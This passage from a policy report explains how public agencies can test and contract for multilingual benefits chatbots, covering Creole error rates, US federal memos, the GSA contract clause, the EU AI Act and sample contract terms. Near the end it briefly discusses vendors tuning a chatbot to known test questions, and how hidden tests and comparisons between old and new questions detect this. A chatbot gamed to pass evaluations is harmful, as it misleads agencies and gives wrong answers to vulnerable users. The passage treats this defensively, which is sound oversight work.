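A low rate of handover to staff in Creole conversations could mean that the chatbot resolved nearly everything, that the button for reaching a person was in English, or that no Creole speaker was available. The agency should count how many people asked for a person, how many reached one who spoke their language, and how long they waited. Guarino, in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, describes a chat service that helped about 1,000 SNAP recipients in spring 2025. Its developers could follow conversations as they happened,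 and the chatbot could pass users on to the team.

Only the graded sample measures accuracy directly. In the example, 23% of the Creole answers were wrong, compared with 6% in English. Because only 60 Creole answers were graded, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 35%, but even 14% would be worse than English. For a language with few conversations, the agency may need to combine several months of them or grade them all.

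The agency can also check what happened to people after they used the chatbot. Guarino's service detected when a recipient's expected deposit did not arrive and then offered help. A benefits office could compare on-time renewal rates for people who asked about renewal in Creole and in English. Differences in income or housing could contribute to a gap, so a gap would be a reason to read the conversations but would not prove that the chatbot caused it.

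This kind of follow-up requires linking conversations to case files, which raises the risk that a remark about immigration status ends up in the wrong record. Publishing monthly figures for 150 Creole speakers in one county could also identify someone, so the agency should combine small groups first.

### Why a low complaint count is weak evidence

Creole users in the example made no complaints, although they received by far the worst answers. As with errors on web pages, the small number of users alone may explain the lack of complaints. If each conversation contains one answer, English users made one complaint for every 60 wrong answers. Creole users received only about 35 wrong answers, so even at the English rate there would be a 56% chance of no complaints (0.983^35 ≈ 0.56).

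The problem is different in Spanish, which has enough users for complaints to appear. About 600 wrong answers led to only four complaints, compared with the ten expected at the English rate. Spanish speakers may have been less likely to notice the errors, know where to complain or feel safe doing so.

Recorded complaints about language access are also rare. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, told the Commission that it received 6,800 civil rights complaints between 2019 and 2024, of which 12 concerned language access. Only four of its 775 complaints about SNAP did. The Commission calls the small number a positive sign, but adds that language barriers can stop people from complaining and that many do not know their rights. This caution seems more convincing, because four complaints in six years, from a programme that serves millions of people, are too few to show much about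 the quality of its translations.

People cannot complain about information they never received. KTVU's *Farmworkers and Spanish-speaking SNAP recipients struggle with immigration and language barriers* reports that some Spanish-speaking families in California did not get notice that their food aid was being cut during the long government shutdown. A community organiser told the station that officials often send such information by email, which some of the families don't have. The station also reports added fear in families whose members have different immigration statuses. Such a family might avoid the chatbot altogether, and its problems would then not appear in the complaints, the satisfaction survey or the sample of graded answers.

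An agency can make complaining easier with a button in the user's language and a form that does not ask for a name. It can also pay community organisations to collect reports of problems and pass them on anonymously. Both measures will probably raise the number of complaints, and a manager who treats the increase as a decline in quality will have a reason to remove the button. The current administration may have little interest in these numbers, since the Department of Agriculture told the Commission in August 2025 that it now judges language-access plans partly by "service delivery in English".

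Even a safe and simple complaint form works only if people know that something went wrong. The woman in Florida may not learn that the chatbot gave her the wrong date until her benefits stop, weeks after she rated the answer helpful. Through an interpreter if necessary, a caseworker could ask everyone whose benefits lapse where they got their information about the deadline.

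## What procurement rules and contracts require vendors to test

An agency that buys its chatbot can run these checks only if the vendor gives it access to the system and its records. American and European purchasing rules increasingly provide for that access, and for testing before and after launch. But none of the main rules requires vendors to report results for every language a chatbot offers, so an agency that wants those results has to ask for them in the contract.

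### When a federal chatbot counts as high-impact

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how US federal agencies use AI. The main one is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its testing requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, someone's access to government services. The approach carried over from the Biden administration to the Trump administration, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both versions to the same decade of advocacy.

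M-25-21 lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Public chatbots are not on the list, but two entries cover related uses. One covers people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits, and decisions about whether they still qualify. The other covers translation, but only when the response is legally binding or the interaction "directly informs an agency decision or action".

If a federal chatbot tells a Creole speaker that her renewal is due on the 30th when it is due on the 15th, she may lose her benefits. The agency could still argue that neither entry applies, because only she acted on the answer. If the chatbot instead translates her description of her household, and a caseworker relies on the translation to decide her claim, the translation entry clearly applies. A chatbot that fills in her application probably falls under the first entry. A cautious official could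 treat the deadline answer as high-impact too, because the memo's general definition doesn't limit "decisions or actions" to the agency's own. However, the list and a footnote both refer to agency decisions.

For a high-impact use, the agency must run tests before launch that reflect expected real-world outcomes. It must also write an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it, and keep monitoring the system after launch. An agency without access to the vendor's code can meet the testing requirement by asking the service questions and studying the answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

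Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's own directive, even its list of prohibited uses. The department includes FEMA, which sent the meaningless Yup'ik instructions, and the agency that handles immigration applications.

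M-25-21 does not require separate results for each language. A test that reflects real-world outcomes ought to include Spanish if people will use the service in Spanish, but an agency could test only in English and still claim to comply.

### What federal contracts must contain

OMB's companion memo on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), applies to contracts put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them. These contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. When the agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose the test data itself. The vendor should not have access to the data, which should be as similar as possible to what the system handles in real use.

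That last condition is probably the best federal argument for testing in Creole. If a tenth of a chatbot's users write in Creole, an all-English test set is not similar to what they type. This is an inference, because the memo doesn't mention users' languages.

M-25-22 encourages but does not require agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. The memo says contracts must not stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but it does not protect sharing them outside the agency. If a federal agency found that a product failed in Vietnamese, its contract could therefore prevent it from warning a state that was about to buy the same product.

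A third memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, contains the only explicit reference to testing across languages. It mainly carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies buying a language model must ask for its acceptable use policy, a summary of its training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased or untruthful output. If their planned use calls for it, they may ask for more, including benchmark scores for accuracy and honesty. The memo says that in some instances "benchmarks to compare performance across multiple languages will be necessary".

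M-26-04 doesn't define those instances. A footnote suggests that public-facing models may need additional documentation, so a Spanish-language benefits chatbot would be an obvious candidate. But the longer list is optional, and the scores on it come from the vendor's own evaluations, which would usually cover the underlying model rather than the agency's finished chatbot. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

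The newest federal rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots among the products the clause covers. GSA put the clause into effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from its existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the government's right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors it chooses. An agency could make differences between languages one of those factors. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the government can run its tests on the system as deployed, which is much more useful than testing the model alone. However, automated tests of written answers usually need an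 automated judge, and these judges are least reliable in the languages where the agency most needs help.

A contractor must also tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the answers less truthful or weakens the safeguards. If an update harms only the Creole answers, a contractor that monitors only English will not identify the change and so will not have to report it.

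### State and city forms

OMB's memos and GSA's clause cover only federal purchases, so they don't bind the Florida agency that answers the woman's question about food assistance. States and cities write their own rules.

Since 2024, California has required bidders to disclose generative AI in what they offer the state, and a department's chief information officer must assess the risk before the department buys it. Under a separate state law, agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about services and benefits must tell them that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human employee. These rules help a department find out what it is buying, but they do not set an accuracy standard for any language.

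The GovAI Coalition, which the City of San José started and whose members are mostly local governments, publishes a fact sheet on which vendors describe their training and test data, their performance measures and the conditions in which the system works poorly. An agency could use the item on poor performance to ask about languages. A vendor could still fill in the form with one overall accuracy figure, so the agency should attach a page with a row for each language and columns for the number of answers graded and who graded them.

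### The EU AI Act and public benefits

The EU's AI Act regulates certain uses of AI as "high-risk", whether a public body buys the system or builds it. One such use is evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. The provider of such a system must test it, manage its risks and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The public body must assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, and must keep its logs for at least six months.

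Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to serve. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring results for each language. If a German benefits office bought a system for refugees who write in Arabic or Ukrainian, it would have a good argument that the provider should report results for both languages. The provider could reply that the Act mentions groups of people, not languages, and that "where appropriate" leaves the choice to it.

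The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions.

A chatbot that only explains the rules, such as which documents a housing claim needs, would probably not be high-risk, because it isn't evaluating anyone's eligibility. A chatbot that asks for someone's income and rent and then tells them they don't qualify arguably is. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. Judging someone's financial situation from their personal data could count as profiling, so an agency could move its chatbot into the high-risk category by adding an eligibility checker.

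An ordinary information chatbot has a much lighter duty. The duty, in force since August 2026, is to make sure people can tell they are dealing with an AI system. Giving a wrong deadline in Arabic would not breach it.

### India's shared language platform

Most of these rules leave each agency to find and test its own product. India has centralised part of the work through Bhashini, a government platform that supplies translation and speech software for Indian languages. A department can connect its service to Bhashini instead of looking for a separate vendor for each language it needs, such as Assamese or Odia.

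Bhashini also has a shared repository for data, models and tests, so developers can compare models for the same language pair on the same sentences. A single department would be unlikely to pay for a translation test covering all 22 languages listed in India's constitution, but AI4Bharat, an Indian research lab that has contributed to the platform, has published one.

But a good translation score would not show that a pension chatbot had found the right rule, so each department would still have to test its own answers. The list of 22 also omits many Indian languages, as the 2011 census counted 121 with at least 10,000 speakers.

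### What a vendor means by "supports"

Vendors often advertise the number of languages their product supports. The word has no agreed meaning, and the evidence behind it varies a great deal:

| What the vendor can show | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The language is in the menu | Someone added it to the menu |
| The model's developer lists the language | The model can probably read and write some of it |
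| A benchmark score in the language | The model did this well on those questions, without the agency's pages |
| Graded answers from the finished chatbot | This version of the product did this well on this test |

The first two claims are almost no evidence that a person would get the right deadline. For instance, the *Omnilingual MT* system covers 1,600 languages but mostly failed in Tzotzil. A claim can also be true of only one part of a product. The model may write good Tamil while the safety filter misses nearly all harmful Tamil content, as WildGuard did in Singapore's test.

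A vendor may also claim to support a language without having tested all of its varieties. A claim to support Mixteco, for example, means little until the vendor says which of the 50 or more variants it tested. A vendor that offers Farsi may never have shown the chatbot's answers to a Dari speaker from Afghanistan.

A buyer can ask every bidder which variant of each language it tested, on which version of the product, how many answers were graded, and by whom. A reply of "We have not tested it" is more useful than a list of 100 languages with no results, and is acceptable if the bidder will let the agency test the language before launch.

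### Contract terms for a chatbot in three languages

Suppose a state agency is buying a benefits chatbot in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. The figures below are invented, and another agency might reasonably choose stricter or looser ones.

The agency writes 400 questions and has speakers produce equally natural versions in all three languages. It gives bidders 30 other questions for practice. Each full test uses 200 of the 400, and graders check whether each answer is accurate and complete.

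An agency can't easily keep its test questions secret from a vendor that hosts the chatbot, because every question passes through the vendor's computers and probably stays in its records. The contract should therefore bar the vendor from using the questions to train or adjust its product, and the agency should replace some of them after each test.

To launch in a language, the chatbot must answer at least 90% of questions correctly in that language and score no more than 5 percentage points below its English score. The agency needs both conditions because the minimum alone would allow a launch in Creole with scores of 99% in English and 90% in Creole, while the limit on the gap alone would allow one with 70% in English and 68% in Creole.

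The contract also lists errors that count as an automatic failure:

- a wrong deadline, amount or form;
- an instruction with its meaning reversed, such as "send" for "do not send";
- a missed emergency;
- a reply in the wrong language or variant;
- a remark about immigration status copied into a record where it does not belong.

The first test gives these results:

| | English | Spanish | Haitian Creole |
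|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 200 | 188 (94%) | 182 (91%) | 172 (86%) |
| Points below English | n/a | 3 | 8 |
| Automatic failures | 0 | 1 | 3 |

English can launch. Creole misses both marks and cannot. Spanish passes on both scores, but one answer gave last year's income limit.

The contract has to specify what happens after a single serious error. If one error delayed the whole Spanish service, very few products would launch, because a chatbot that makes a serious error in 1 of every 200 answers has a 63% chance of making at least one in a 200-question test. A more workable rule is to block only the affected topic. For example, if the error was about income limits, the Spanish chatbot launches but gives an approved answer to questions on that topic until the vendor fixes the problem and the chatbot passes a new set of questions about it.

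The contract should also state whether the 90% minimum applies to the measured score or allows for chance variation in the test. If the chatbot later scores 90.5% on 200 questions in Creole, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 86%. An agency that wanted to be confident of at least 90% accuracy would need about 189 correct answers out of 200. It might require this for questions about deadlines and accept a measured score of 90% for general information.

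The vendor must give notice before it changes the model, the chatbot's instructions, the search software or the filter, so that the agency can retest the chatbot. Any of these changes can affect one language more than another. Zava reports that GSA's clause calls for contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide access to a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 before a minor one. Fifteen days is tight for Creole, because two graders who can each spare five hours a week would need 14 days for a 20-hour test. The agency could first run 60 high-stakes questions and save the full test for major changes.

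A vendor may not control when its model is retired, because many vendors build on another company's model. Under GSA's clause, these vendors only have to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do their best to provide the replacement. In one case that Zava describes, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire a Claude model. The state's contract can require that when the old model is retired, any language that has not passed its retest stays switched off.

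For each conversation, the vendor must log the language the person chose, the language of the reply, any intermediate translation, the pages retrieved, the filter's decision and the model version. GSA's clause gives the government a summary of such steps, but only if the system performs and records them. A state should therefore require the vendor to keep these records and give the state access to them. It should also set a date for deleting the logs, because they will contain details about people's families and health.

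Agency staff can turn off the chatbot's Creole service within an hour, without the vendor's permission and without affecting English or Spanish. Users then see a translated message with the number of an interpreter line. Will reports that GSA's clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. But if managers can only suspend the whole service, they will hesitate to cut off 40,000 English conversations a month because of a fault affecting 150 in Creole.

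To reinforce these terms, the agency could pay for each language separately, starting when the chatbot passes its tests in that language, and stop paying for any language it has to switch off because of the vendor's errors.

### Objections to testing each language

Testing costs the most per user for the languages with the fewest speakers. At the rates in the earlier grading example, a full test costs about $1,200 per language and a 60-question retest about $360. Two full tests and four retests a year would cost $3,840 per language, or $38,400 for ten languages, not counting the caseworkers' time. A state could probably afford that. For a small county, the testing might cost more than the chatbot, and the county would do better to use a chatbot that the state had tested or to stay with approved answers.

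Vendors may respond to strict terms by dropping languages with few speakers. A bidder will probably omit Creole if it can lose money for failing in it but not for leaving it out. Sellers have already resisted unusual terms. For example, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that GSA's June draft departed from common commercial practice, although that complaint was not about languages.

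An agency can reduce this risk by requiring bids to include Creole but allowing vendors to provide it in different ways. A vendor whose model writes poor Creole could offer approved answers on 50 common topics and an interpreter for everything else. It seems better to cover fewer topics than to lower the pass mark for Creole. A lower mark would also attract more bids, but the chatbot would give more wrong deadlines to people who are less able to notice them. If no vendor can pass even with fewer topics, the agency learns before launch that the product isn't ready in Creole.

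Vendors who know the test questions can also tune a chatbot to answer them without improving it elsewhere, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to check for this. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a June draft that let the government test without notice, on benchmarks it had not disclosed. A state could do the same by mixing test questions with ordinary traffic. It could also compare scores on old and new questions. If the chatbot gets 95% on questions from the last test and 82% on equally hard new ones, the vendor has probably tuned it to the test.

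Tests also become outdated. If the income limit has changed since a question was written, a chatbot will pass by giving the old figure and fail by giving the new one. Each question should have a named caseworker who updates its official answer in every language, and an expiry date after which graders cannot use it until someone has checked it.

Agencies would save the most by sharing a test set. Much of the food-assistance programme is federal, so Florida, Massachusetts and New York could share Creole questions about it and each add its own deadlines and phone numbers. M-25-22 required GSA to build an online library of purchasing tools, but only federal executive agencies can use it, so states would need their own arrangement.

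However, sharing makes a test easier to game, because a vendor with contracts in all three states would see the same questions three times. The states could publish a common set of questions for vendors to practise on, share a second set only among themselves, and each keep a smaller private set for deciding whether to launch. They could also share the results if none of their contracts forbids it.
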